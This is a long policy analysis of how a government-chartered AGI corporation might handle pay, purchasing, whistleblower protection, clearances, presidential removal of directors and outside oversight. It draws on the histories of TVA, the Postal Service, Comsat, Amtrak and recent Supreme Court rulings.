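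Agencies make purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which generally requires open competition for contracts. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, and the protest usually freezes the contract for up to 100 days.

A federal corporation is not automatically exempt from these rules. The federal purchasing regulation defines executive agencies to include the wholly owned corporations listed in Title 31, so an AGI corporation would need its own exemption. Later legal changes can also undo an exemption. Congress once let the government hire lawyers, engineers and experts for rural electrification without regard to the civil service laws. According to a note in the U.S. Code, that permission became obsolete after a 1941 executive order moved most such jobs into the competitive civil service.

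### How TVA hires and pays

TVA's charter, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, lets the chief executive appoint staff "without regard to the provisions of the civil service laws." The charter instead bans any political test in hiring or promotion and requires TVA to choose people on "merit and efficiency." The President must remove any director he finds guilty of breaking this rule, and the board must remove any of its own appointees it finds guilty.

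The merit clause would be worth copying because a national AGI project will be under pressure to hire loyalists, but its enforcement is weak. Enforcement depends on the President, who is the most likely source of political pressure, and on a board he appoints. The clause gives rejected applicants no way to challenge the decision.

TVA gained its freedom over pay much later than its freedom over hiring. From 1933 until the 2004 reforms took effect, no regular employee could earn a higher salary than the board members. By 1981 a director earned $52,750, and inflation had cut the value of that salary by about 40 percent since 1969. According to GAO's *Limitations Imposed by Law on Salaries of Executive Officers*, TVA told a Senate committee that it was struggling to keep its top managers and proposed two changes to the law, neither of which was enacted. In October 1981 the board approved payments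 of up to $36,000 a year for as many as 75 executives who agreed to stay for three years.

TVA's lawyers argued that these payments were "compensation" and not "salary," so the limit did not apply. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, disagreed, partly because TVA had just tried and failed to get the law changed. Another GAO review, *Information on Compensation for Top Managers*, also found that TVA had improperly used supplemental and relocation payments to get around its salary limits. An AGI corporation with a low salary limit would probably look for similar workarounds, such as employing its best-paid people through contractors.

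The 2004 law removed the ceiling. The board now sets pay using a yearly survey of similar jobs in private industry, at publicly owned utilities and in federal, state and local government. It must approve any salary above the General Schedule maximum and all pay for managers who report directly to the chief executive.

Pay at the top then rose to private-sector levels. In August 2020, just after firing two directors over outsourcing and pay, President Trump said that chief executive Jeff Lyash earned $8 million a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump fires the Tennessee Valley Authority chair*. Lyash's pay passed $10.5 million in the 2024 budget year, though TVA says it pays its chief executive less than most of the industry does (Mattise, 2025, *America's largest public utility just appointed a new CEO*). When the board reviewed the chief executive's pay after the 2020 dismissals,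 its chairman, John Ryder, called it a "relatively small number" among utility chief executives, the Daily Journal reported.

In March 2026 Trump tried again. The White House's *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026) directs the board to give more weight to government salaries in its survey and to consider capping every employee's total pay at $500,000. The charter left room for this, because the survey already covers government jobs and the law does not fix how much each comparison should count. The board formally kept the decision, but Trump's appointees held a majority of its seats (Camacho, *Trump asks TVA to cut CEO's salary by over 90%*, 2026).

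The ceiling would have cut the income of more than 200 people, according to Camacho's *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace* (2026). Chief executive Don Moul, who had earned about $5 million in 2025, announced within weeks that he would retire (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *TVA CEO Moul to retire this summer*). TVA also eliminated 15 executive positions and froze executive pay for the rest of the fiscal year. But Energy Central, citing the Knoxville News Sentinel, reported that TVA did not seem eager to adopt a fixed ceiling and planned to keep basing pay on market medians.

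The pay cut fell mainly on the CEO's job. The board set the salary of Moul's successor, Mike Skaggs, at $500,000, and he is now by far the lowest-paid of TVA's top executives, according to *Retired TVA CEO Don Moul made $9.5M last year* (Dassow, 2026). Moul's severance alone was $2.5 million, five times Skaggs's annual salary.

It is hard to say whether freer pay made TVA better at its job. The claim that low pay was driving managers away in 1981 came from TVA itself, which was asking to pay them more. The closest thing to a test is the 2026 pay cut, after which TVA still filled the chief executive's post. Skaggs, a nuclear veteran, came out of retirement to take it, and the board made him permanent in November (Everett, 2026, *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*). That is some evidence that a public body can find a capable leader for much less pay, but weaker evidence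 that it can recruit young researchers with competing offers.

### The Postal Service and Comsat

The Postal Service also runs its own personnel system. The 1970 law requires it to keep pay comparable to the private sector's and bans political recommendations for postal jobs, which had long been given out as patronage. Postal unions bargain over wages under the same labor law that covers private companies, except that their members may not strike. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration board decides.

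Executive pay is more limited. Basic salary cannot exceed the top rate for cabinet officers, which the Office of Personnel Management's *Rates of Basic Pay for the Executive Schedule (EX)* (2026) lists as $253,100. With bonuses, up to twelve people in critical posts can earn 120 percent of the Vice President's salary, or about $351,000 in 2026.

The Postal Service's pay rules have worked fairly well for letter carriers and clerks. Economists working for the Postal Service have argued in arbitration that its workers earn clearly more than similar private-sector workers, which the unions dispute. An AGI corporation would instead need a lot of freedom at the top of the pay scale, where competition for staff is fiercest.

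Comsat was a private employer, so its board set officers' pay. The 1962 law's main conditions were that officers had to be American citizens and could not draw a salary from anyone else. Comsat had less freedom in purchasing, because the law required the Federal Communications Commission to ensure effective competition when the company bought equipment and services, including competitive bidding where appropriate. Congress can therefore impose a public purchasing rule on a private company, which might be useful if an AGI corporation took Comsat's form.

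### Competing for AI researchers

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management launched Tech Force, a recruiting program mostly for early-career technologists, with advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Those are good salaries in most of the economy, but leading AI companies offer far more. The same month, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. In the summer of 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

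| Job or rule | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| General Schedule maximum, 2026 | $197,200 |
| Senior federal executives and scientists, total pay limit, 2026 | $292,300 |
| Up to twelve critical Postal Service executives, 2026 | About $351,000 |
| Ceiling Trump proposed for TVA, 2026 | $500,000 |
| OpenAI's head of preparedness, as advertised in 2025 | $555,000 plus shares |
| Average stock-based pay at OpenAI, 2025 | About $1.5 million, on top of salary |
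| TVA's chief executive, fiscal 2024 | $10.5 million |
| Meta's reported offer to one researcher, 2025 | About $62.5 million |

Offers like Meta's are rare, so a public body should not plan around them. The OpenAI average is a better guide, although very large awards to a few people raise it and its value depends on the share price.

Legally, a charter like TVA's could close most of this gap, since TVA has paid one person seven times OpenAI's average stock award. Paying 2,000 people $1.5 million each would cost $3 billion a year, which is less than one week of OpenAI's average planned spending on compute. On these numbers, it would make little sense for a corporation buying chips at that rate to save money on researchers.

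The harder problem is that a wholly owned corporation has no shares to offer its staff. The Tennessee Valley Authority (2025) reports "N/A" for common stock in its annual filing to investors. Many people at AI labs hold stock because they expect it to become worth several times more, and a government salary offers no equivalent gain. The corporation could offer large deferred bonuses, but it would have to decide what to reward. TVA ties bonuses to performance measures fixed in advance, and its inspector general checks the results (TVA Office of the Inspector General, *Independent Report on the Agreed-Upon Procedures*, 2025). Measures such as revenue or model capability would give an AGI corporation's staff a personal reason to sell more or move faster, which a public project may exist partly to avoid. Rewarding safety would be better, but nobody can measure it as reliably as a power plant's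 output.

The political limit would probably matter more than either of these. A $500,000 ceiling is two and a half times the General Schedule maximum and would be enough for many engineers, security specialists and safety researchers, especially those drawn to public service. But it is only a third of the average stock award at OpenAI, which comes on top of salary. Few of the researchers the labs compete hardest for would accept it for long unless the corporation also had the best computers or the only legal project. TVA's executives could defend their pay by noting that chief executives at other utilities earn more. An AGI corporation that paid hundreds of researchers seven-figure salaries would be much harder to defend in a congressional hearing.

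The corporation would need an exemption from the General Schedule, but that probably would not be enough. The exemption would let it compete for good technical staff, but it would still trail private labs in recruiting the few hundred most sought-after people. A chartered private company like Comsat would not have this problem because it could offer stock.

### Buying chips, power and data centers

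TVA's purchasing rules take up about a paragraph of the U.S. Code. TVA must advertise for bids far enough ahead to allow competition, except in an emergency, for purchases up to $25,000, or for spare parts or supplemental equipment for something it has already bought. It may weigh quality, delivery time and the bidder's record along with price. Beyond that, TVA may make contracts on whatever terms it considers necessary, and GAO can't disallow spending that the board has judged necessary to carry out the Act.

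Some of these rules would suit an AGI corporation very well. The exception for supplemental equipment would probably let it keep expanding a computing cluster with the same supplier after one competition. Delivery time can count for more than price, which makes sense when a six-month delay could make the chips much less useful. But the $25,000 threshold has not changed since 1983. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that one of its Blackwell chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so the small-purchase exception would not cover even one.

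TVA adds its own purchasing rules to those in the statute. TVA's policy allows purchases without competition for several reasons, including emergencies, sole suppliers and software maintenance that only the developer can provide (TVA Office of the Inspector General, 2017). Sole-source, supplemental and emergency purchases need a written justification. Most of an AGI corporation's large purchases might fit one of these exceptions, because few companies make leading AI chips or can rent out computing on the scale it would need. The purchasing rules would then do little to protect the public from a bad price.

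Conflicts of interest would also be worse than at a power company. The big cloud companies that rent out computing are also developing AI models, and some of the corporation's managers would have worked for them or would hope to. TVA's charter requires a conflict-of-interest policy for directors and staff, and directors must disclose to Congress any investments in the energy industry. An AGI charter would need at least equivalent rules for AI and chip stocks, and probably a ban on holding them.

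A TVA-style charter could let an AGI corporation take land by eminent domain, as TVA can and private labs can't. Eminent domain is compulsory purchase at a price a court can set, so the corporation could assemble a site for a data center and its transmission lines even if some owners refused to sell. It would still need electricity. TVA expects its region alone to need 11 to 32 gigawatts of new capacity by 2040, so the corporation would be competing for turbines and grid connections with utilities that are already short of them. Construction would also carry some public obligations. TVA's contractors, for example, must pay building workers at least the prevailing local wage.

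The purchasing exemption is therefore useful mainly because it saves time. It avoids months of bid protests, lets managers sign when capacity becomes available and fits the multi-year contracts that computing requires. It would do little about scarcity, and it removes some rules that make favoritism visible.

### Job protection and whistleblowers

The same exemptions that let a corporation hire quickly also make its staff easier to fire. Most career civil servants can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency. Federal law denies that appeal to most TVA and Postal Service employees, except veterans. Union members can usually go to arbitration under their contracts, but AI researchers rarely belong to a union.

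A safety researcher might think a model is too dangerous to release while her manager disagrees. If the manager can fire her without outside review, she is less likely to object. In an ordinary company she might go to a competitor or talk to a reporter, but a national AGI project might have no competitor, and talking to a reporter might be a crime.

The main federal statute protecting whistleblowers exempts government corporations from most of its rules on personnel abuses, but not from its ban on retaliating against whistleblowers. A TVA employee who faces retaliation for reporting lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety can therefore complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates such cases. Postal workers cannot, and depend mostly on the Postal Service's own policy and its inspector general. An AGI corporation modeled on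 the Postal Service would have the same gap unless its charter closed it.

Even the better version has gaps. The law does not protect people in jobs that the government classes as policy-making, and the President can exclude other jobs if he finds that good administration requires it. He can also exclude an agency, or a unit of one, whose main function is foreign intelligence, which might describe part of a secret AGI project. The law also does not protect public disclosure of classified information. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some lab employees who report catastrophic risks. A state probably could not enforce such a law against a federal corporation, so a researcher who moved from a private lab to the public project might lose protection.

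Departments protect their employees less than they used to, however. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees who influence policy, and estimated that about 50,000 jobs could move into it. People in those jobs lose their right to appeal a dismissal, and their own agencies handle their whistleblower complaints instead of the Office of Special Counsel. Senior staff on an AGI project inside the Department of Energy could easily fall into this category. The corporation's weaker protections are still a disadvantage compared with an ordinary agency, but no longer a large one.

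### Security clearances

If the project handled classified work, security clearances would reduce the benefit of its hiring exemption. A charter could drop the rule that mostly limits ordinary competitive hiring to citizens, but clearances normally require citizenship too, which would exclude much of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that among leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Some of them have since become citizens, but investigators also look closely at foreign relatives and money, and an investigation can take many months.

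Security clearances give managers another way to remove people. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board can't review the reasons for denying a clearance. An employee who loses a clearance usually loses the job too. Federal law bans revoking a clearance to retaliate against a whistleblower, but appeals go to officials inside the executive branch.

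The corporation could limit the harm from clearance requirements by applying them only to people who handle the model weights or work with the military. Others could work on safety research, evaluation and ordinary products without a clearance, which would considerably enlarge the hiring pool. But good safety research often needs direct access to the most capable models, so the researchers the project most needs to hear from may still need clearances, which would make them easier to silence.

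## Who can remove the board

A board is independent only if its members can vote against the President and keep their jobs. The power to dismiss directors matters at every meeting, whereas the power to appoint them matters only when a seat opens every few years. Suppose the President wants an AGI corporation to release a model before an election, and the directors think the model is unsafe. Long terms and limits on party membership would do little to help them if he could fire them immediately without giving a reason.

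Under American law, the President can remove some officials at will, without needing a reason, and others only for cause, meaning stated faults such as neglect of duty. TVA's directors have never had for-cause protection. The Postal Service's governors have it by statute, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the same protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and its reasoning would probably apply to a government-owned AGI corporation too.

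### TVA's directors

TVA's first chairman, Arthur Morgan, accused his two fellow directors of dishonesty. In March 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt called all three to the White House and asked Morgan for evidence. Morgan refused to give any, and Roosevelt fired him. Morgan sued, arguing that the TVA Act named only two ways to remove a director. Congress could do it by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the President does not sign, or the President could do it if the director had applied a political test in hiring.

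In *Morgan v. TVA* (1940), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled for the government. The judges held that Congress had not taken away the President's general removal power by listing those two grounds. They also found that TVA's work was mainly executive, because it built dams, generated electricity and managed government property.

Directors now serve five-year terms, but Chief Justice John Roberts explained in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that a term without for-cause protection limits how long an official can serve and does not guarantee a minimum time in office.

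In August 2020, President Trump fired the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), James Thompson, and another director, Richard Howorth. He objected to TVA's plan to outsource about 200 technology jobs to companies that relied on foreign workers. TVA dropped the plan within days. The plan may have been bad, and many people in the region were glad to see it go, but dismissing directors can quickly change a board's decision.

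The 2025 dismissals did more damage because they left TVA's board without a quorum, the five of nine members it needs to take binding decisions. Trump fired Michelle Moore in late March, new chairman Joe Ritch on April 1, and Beth Geer in June. Ritch's dismissal left four directors and Geer's left three. The board had appointed Moul chief executive on March 31, the day before it lost its quorum.

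TVA told investors that directors without a quorum could continue operations as the full board had directed, but could not start new programs or change direction. The board therefore could not adopt the long-term energy plan that TVA had published in draft in September 2024, or approve major new plants or rate changes. Work that the full board had authorized went ahead, including TVA's May 2025 application for a federal permit to build a small nuclear reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee.

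An AGI corporation whose board lost its quorum would have a similar problem. Its staff could continue a training run the old board had approved, but the remaining directors might be unable to order a pause, because that would be a change of direction. Day-to-day power would pass to the chief executive, who would have no working board to answer to and a strong reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

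Firing directors did not give Trump immediate control of TVA. He could not install acting directors because the law on temporary appointments excludes the boards of government corporations. He had to wait for the Senate, which confirmed four of his nominees in December 2025. They took office in January, restoring the quorum TVA had lost about nine months earlier. In February 2026 the new board voted to keep two Tennessee coal plants, Kingston and Cumberland, running past their planned closing dates. It has also moved ahead with the delayed energy plan.

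Nine months is a long delay for a President who wants something done, and Senate confirmation gives moderate senators some influence over who comes next. Senate confirmation is the best protection TVA's structure offers against a takeover. But it does not protect directors from removal, and a President whose party controls the Senate can still take over the board by waiting for the Senate to confirm replacements.

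### The Postal Service's governors

The 1970 law gives the Postal Service's governors seven-year terms and lets the President remove them only for cause. The governors, rather than the President, now appoint the Postmaster General, and they can dismiss him.

The best-known test of this protection came in the last weeks of George H. W. Bush's presidency. The governors wanted the Postal Service to argue its own position, against the Justice Department's, in a court case over postal rates. Bush ordered them to withdraw and threatened to remove those who refused. In January 1993 a federal judge blocked the removals. Bush left office a few days later, and the appeals court then threw out the ruling as moot, so the governors' win set no binding precedent.

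A President can also weaken a board without firing anyone, by leaving seats empty. The Postal Service had no governors from December 2016 to August 2018 because Presidents Obama and Trump and the Senate failed to fill the seats. The Export-Import Bank, a government corporation that finances American exports, lacked a quorum from 2015 to 2019 for much the same reason and could not approve deals above $10 million.

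In August 2026 the Postal Service's board was again short of members. It had six, with four nominations pending, according to The New Republic's *Trump Is Tightening His Corrupt Grip on the U.S. Postal Service*. The six were four governors, the Postmaster General and his deputy. Six is the quorum, so the full board could not have acted if any of them had left.

Trump appears to have relied on appointments instead of removals. The law allows no more than five governors from one party, but as of July he had nominated only Republicans, according to Heckman and Wagner's *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (2026). Derek Kan, a sitting governor, is also a Republican, so confirming all four nominees would bring the party to its limit of five and give it a majority of the governors. That majority could replace the Postmaster General. The New Republic reported that three of the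 nominees had openly questioned the 2020 election results. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, demanded a freeze on the nominations, according to Common Dreams' *Warning of Partisan Takeover, Senate Democrat Demands Freeze on Trump Postal Board* (2026).

The governors' protection did not keep the Postal Service out of the dispute over mail ballots either. On September 4, senators wrote to the four governors and Steiner that the service had finalized its ballot rule "at the behest of President Trump" and despite an active court order (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026). Steiner insists that he is not political, according to PBS News' *Postal Service leader tested by Trump's mail voting crackdown* (2026). Whatever Steiner's motives, a President can get a lot from a protected board without removing anyone.

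### The Supreme Court's two decisions of June 2026

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Federal law allowed their removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." He alleged none of these and wrote that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, relying mainly on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had ruled that Roosevelt could not fire an FTC member without cause.

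The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Roberts began from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President. The President can't carry out the laws alone, so he acts through officers who use his power, not their own. Voters can hold him responsible for those officers only if he can dismiss them. Roberts argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first departments. The Court confirmed it in *Myers* (1926), a case about the postmaster of Portland, Oregon.

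The 1935 decision had avoided this rule by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial." Roberts rejected those labels. He concluded that the FTC is executive because it writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and judges cases against them, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that there was no evidence the founders adopted a general rule of at-will removal. She also pointed out that Congress had built dozens of agencies around for-cause protection. Roberts replied that a practice being common does not make it constitutional.

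The ruling left one exception, which is that a body exercising "no part of the executive power" may still have protected members. The Court declined to define where executive power ends, but Roberts noted that Congress has also chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, which nobody thinks have executive power. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part of the opinion, so it has only five votes. According to Jones Day (2026), the decision does not directly settle the protection of lower-ranking officers and career staff, though it opens the way for arguments that the President may remove them too.

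On the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only for cause. Trump had said that Cook might have made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. The Court held, five to four, that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that a social media post saying "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that requirement.

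Roberts relied on history to explain the different outcomes. The majority did not say that the Federal Reserve exercises no executive power, though people often give that explanation. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, were both largely free of the President's control, and Roberts placed the Federal Reserve in that tradition. Thomas objected that those banks had no sovereign power, while the Federal Reserve regulates much of the economy. In a footnote, Roberts cautioned that the ruling did not mean Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy.

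The *Cook* decision shows charter drafters what strong removal protection includes. An official who has a fixed term and can be removed only for cause has a right to notice and a hearing. The cause must be substantial, and a court can keep the official in office while it considers the case. Slaughter, by contrast, was out of her job for most of her lawsuit because the Supreme Court had suspended the order reinstating her.

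### When a corporation counts as part of the government

The constitutional rule applies only to the government, so Congress might try to avoid it by declaring the AGI corporation private. *Lebron*, the 1995 Amtrak case, shows the limits of such a declaration. Amtrak refused to rent the artist Michael Lebron a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station because his work, which criticized the Coors brewing family, was political. Lebron claimed that the refusal violated the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. Amtrak replied that its statute said it was not a government agency.

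Lebron won by eight votes to one. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's test, a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law, did so to pursue governmental objectives, and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. At the time, the President directly appointed six of Amtrak's nine directors. Congress's disclaimer could still settle matters within Congress's control, such as whether the Freedom of Information Act applied.

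The Court went further in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Congress had given Amtrak a share in writing performance standards for passenger trains. The standards affected the freight railroads whose tracks Amtrak used, and those railroads argued that Congress could not give such power to a private company. All nine justices agreed that the lower court had been wrong to treat Amtrak as private. The majority cited the government's ownership of more than 90 percent of the stock, its control over the board, the goals Congress set and subsidies of more than $1 billion a year. It also noted that the executive branch understood most of the directors to be removable without cause.

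Neither case settled whether Congress may protect a corporation's directors from removal. But together they make it very hard to argue that a government-owned corporation whose board the President appoints is private. A wholly owned AGI corporation would meet every part of Scalia's test from the start.

### Whether an AGI corporation would be executive

The better argument for protecting its directors from removal is that the corporation would be part of the government without exercising executive power. Roberts's three powers all involve acting on people without their consent. An AGI corporation would sell access to its models, and customers could refuse to buy. It would not write rules for other labs, judge cases or bring enforcement suits. Roberts also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties." On that reading,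 a public AI developer looks more like a state-owned bank or a university laboratory than the FTC.

Supporters could add that Congress chartered the First and Second Banks as commercial corporations for public purposes, and that *Cook* treats their independence as a legitimate tradition. Advanced AI also resembles the monetary system in that a President facing an election has short-term reasons to misuse it, and the damage could last a long time.

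The argument that the President can remove the board is stronger. TVA also sells a service to willing customers and regulates very little, yet the judges in *Morgan* found in 1940 that its work was executive, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still fully in force. The only independent agencies that Roberts clearly allowed are those that assist Congress with its own work, which doesn't include running an AI lab. The banking tradition doesn't help the board much either, because those banks were privately run, and Roberts defended the Federal Reserve on grounds specific to monetary policy.

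Defense work would make the legal case for an independent board nearly hopeless. The President is commander in chief, and a corporation that designed weapons, ran cyber operations or analyzed intelligence would be doing his work under any theory. Even Slaughter's lawyers left room for the President to control officials who use his exclusive powers. Congress did provide that members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran nuclear weapons production from 1947, could be removed only for cause. But the FTC lost similar protection despite long practice.

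Eminent domain would help the corporation build data centers, but it would also weaken the case for protecting its board from removal. Taking land from an unwilling owner is the kind of action against private parties that Roberts had in mind.

Courts in these cases look at an office's legal powers, but an AGI that could break into foreign networks or monitor a whole population would give the people in charge of it great coercive capacity even if no statute allowed them to use it. One could argue that no unelected board should hold such power, so the President, whom voters can replace, must control it. One could also argue that the President should not be able to take personal command of it by firing a few directors. Courts seem likely to prefer the first argument because it fits the logic of *Slaughter*, but the second concern is at least as serious.

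The White House has already read *Slaughter* broadly. On July 9, 2026, it fired the last two Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission by email (Erickson and Banco 2026, *Trump fires Election Assistance Commission members ahead of midterms*), and the only remaining Republican resigned. The commission certifies voting systems and shares information on running elections, a very different role from the FTC's. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* quotes a White House official as saying that "the Slaughter decision gives the President precedence to do so." This is only the administration's interpretation, and courts may read the ruling more narrowly. But a fired director would have to sue and wait, and the corporation would have to manage without her.

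The Postal Service's governors are in nearly as weak a position as an AGI board would be. The Postal Service is part of the executive branch by law, its inspectors investigate crimes, and the official in *Myers* was a postmaster. Even Slaughter accepted that the President could fire an officer like Myers at will. The ballot rule would also make the governors' protection from removal harder to defend in court, because it imposes requirements on states and voters. No court had ruled on that protection by early September 2026, when four governors were still in office.

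A drafter should assume that any for-cause removal clause for a government-owned AGI corporation would fail. The corporation itself would probably survive, because when the Court finds a removal clause unconstitutional, it usually strikes only that clause and leaves the rest of the law in force. Congress could therefore grant the corporation broad powers, expecting an independent board to use them, and end up with the same powers under a board that the President can fire at will.

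In his concurring opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them. The agencies' powers still exist, he wrote, and "have just been reassigned to the President." Congress can't easily take them back, since the President can veto a repeal. When Congress decides how much power to give an AGI corporation, it would do better to assume that the President will control it.

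If the President can remove the directors at will, a chief safety officer whom the board appoints and can dismiss only for cause would have a single layer of protection, which might be lawful. The Court has allowed one layer for some lower-ranking officers. In 2010 it struck down a second layer, when a protected board reported to officials whom the Court assumed were also protected. The President could still appoint directors willing to find a cause, but the officer could demand a hearing, which would at least make the dispute visible.

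There is also a respectable argument for at-will removal. Voters cannot punish anyone when an independent board makes a disastrous decision. Roberts added in *Slaughter* that agencies free of the President often become more dependent on Congress, so they may not be independent of politics at all. That argument is persuasive for a department building ordinary public works. It is less persuasive for AGI, because the danger is that a President could use the system to escape accountability to voters, and elections every four years are a slow remedy for that.

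### A private board

Congress could avoid the removal problem by giving up control of the board. At Comsat, the communications carriers that owned stock chose six directors and the other shareholders chose another six. Even if the President had found a way to dismiss his three appointees, those twelve could have kept running the company without them.

According to the Supreme Court, the President appointed and could remove five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, the same one-fifth share as at Comsat. Andrew Jackson could not control the board, so in 1832 he vetoed the bill that would have renewed the bank's charter. If an AGI corporation's charter or its permission to spend had an expiration date, a hostile President could also veto the renewal.

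Comsat was less private at the start, when the President appointed its first directors, called incorporators. They ran the company until the first shareholders' meeting in 1964. An AGI corporation would make many of its most important decisions in its first two years, including whom to hire, whose chips to buy and how to secure its models, so temporary directors could do a lot that later ones would find hard to undo.

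| Body | Seats the President fills | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| First Bank of the United States, 1791 | 0 of 25 | Private direction, partly government-owned |
| Second Bank of the United States, 1816 | 5 of 25 | Mostly private direction, partly government-owned |
| Comsat, 1962 | 3 of 15 | Private company by statute |
| Amtrak, at the time of *Lebron* | 6 of 9 | Government, for constitutional rights |
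| US Institute of Peace | 12 of 15 | Independent nonprofit by statute; probably executive, according to an appeals panel |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | 9 of 9 | Private nonprofit by statute |
| TVA | 9 of 9 | Wholly owned government corporation |

The organizations in the middle of this range are the most awkward, because Congress called them independent but let the President appoint most or all of their boards. The independence of two of them was tested in 2025.

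The Corporation for Public Broadcasting passed federal money to public radio and television stations. Under its statute, it was not a government agency. In April 2025 the White House emailed three of its five remaining directors to say they had been removed. The corporation sued, arguing that the President had no power to remove directors of a private nonprofit, and changed its bylaws to require a two-thirds vote of the other directors for any removal. In June a federal judge refused to issue an injunction, but the three directors kept serving. The Justice Department sued them in July.

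Congress made the dispute nearly irrelevant that month when, at Trump's request, it canceled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the corporation for the next two years. The Senate vote was 51 to 48. The directors had kept their seats, but the corporation let most of its staff go by the end of September, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it. An AGI corporation that earned its own money would be much harder to close this way.

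Directors of the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984 to help prevent and end conflicts abroad, had stronger protection. The President could remove them only for serious faults or on the recommendation of most of the board or of the relevant congressional committees. In March 2025 the White House fired the appointed directors anyway. The secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University held the remaining seats because of their jobs. They replaced the institute's president the same day, and within days the new management controlled the building.

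In May a federal judge, Beryl Howell, ruled the takeover illegal. She found that the institute did not exercise executive power, because its work was research, training and mediation and it had no authority over anyone. In June three appeals judges suspended her ruling. They thought the institute probably did exercise executive power, because promoting peace abroad on the government's behalf is part of foreign policy. Their decision was preliminary, but it is bad news for an AGI board, because if mediating in other countries' conflicts is executive work, then supplying AI to the Pentagon surely is too.

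The institute's case also shows the danger of reserving seats for cabinet members, though such seats seem a sensible way to represent the government's interests. When the President fired everyone else, the officials in those seats became the whole board. Unlike at TVA, he did not have to wait for the Senate.

A charter like Comsat's would avoid most of this, but shareholders would decide who controls the corporation, and they can be as impatient as Presidents. Some of the carriers that elected six of Comsat's directors also owned undersea cables that competed with its satellites. A similar conflict of interest would arise today if a cloud company or chipmaker had seats on the board of an AGI corporation that buys from it.

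Private boards can also lose a confrontation with their own management. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, and the President had no power to remove them, but they could not enforce their decision without the support of the employees and of Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing.

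## Audit, regulation and lawsuits as outside checks

A President can replace a board and managers can thwart one, so a charter also has to let outsiders examine the corporation. Auditors, regulators, members of Congress, investors and judges have all examined TVA, Comsat or the Postal Service, though their powers differed widely.

| Check | Who acts | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
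| Financial audit | An accounting firm or the inspector general | Accounts, contracts, controls on spending | Nothing directly, though a bad report alarms lenders |
| GAO | The Comptroller General, who works for Congress | Most records of a federal body | Access to records, sometimes through a court |
| Inspector general | An official inside the corporation | All its records | Documents, by subpoena |
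| Congress | Committees | Whatever they can get or subpoena | Testimony and, with a new law, anything |
| Sector regulator | For example, the Postal Regulatory Commission | Whatever its statute covers | Prices, licenses, fines |
| Securities disclosure | The SEC and investors | Published financial reports | Accurate reporting |
| Freedom of information | Anyone who asks | Records outside nine exemptions | Release, through a court |
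| Lawsuits | Injured people, rivals, states | Evidence that a judge makes the corporation hand over | Damages, or an order to stop |

The federal officials who can learn the most about a corporation usually have the least power to give it orders. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, so he is much better protected from the President than a regulator is. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO can therefore report that a corporation is wasting money but can't order it to stop. Regulators can give orders, but since *Slaughter* the President can probably fire them at will, so apart from judges, almost no federal official who can order a corporation to change course is now independent of him.

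Congress can order nearly anything, but only with majority support. After Roosevelt fired TVA chairman Arthur Morgan in 1938, a joint committee investigated the agency, and the committee's majority rejected Morgan's charges. Members of the minority party can ask questions but usually can't issue subpoenas, so congressional oversight is weakest when the President's party controls both houses.

### GAO and TVA's accounts

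GAO once claimed much more power over TVA than it has now. Congress created the office of Comptroller General in 1921 to approve government spending in advance and audit it afterward. John McCarl, a Republican, was the first to hold the office and served until 1936. Roosevelt tried and failed twice to weaken it. If McCarl decided that a department had no legal authority for a payment, he could disallow it, and the official responsible might have to repay the money himself.

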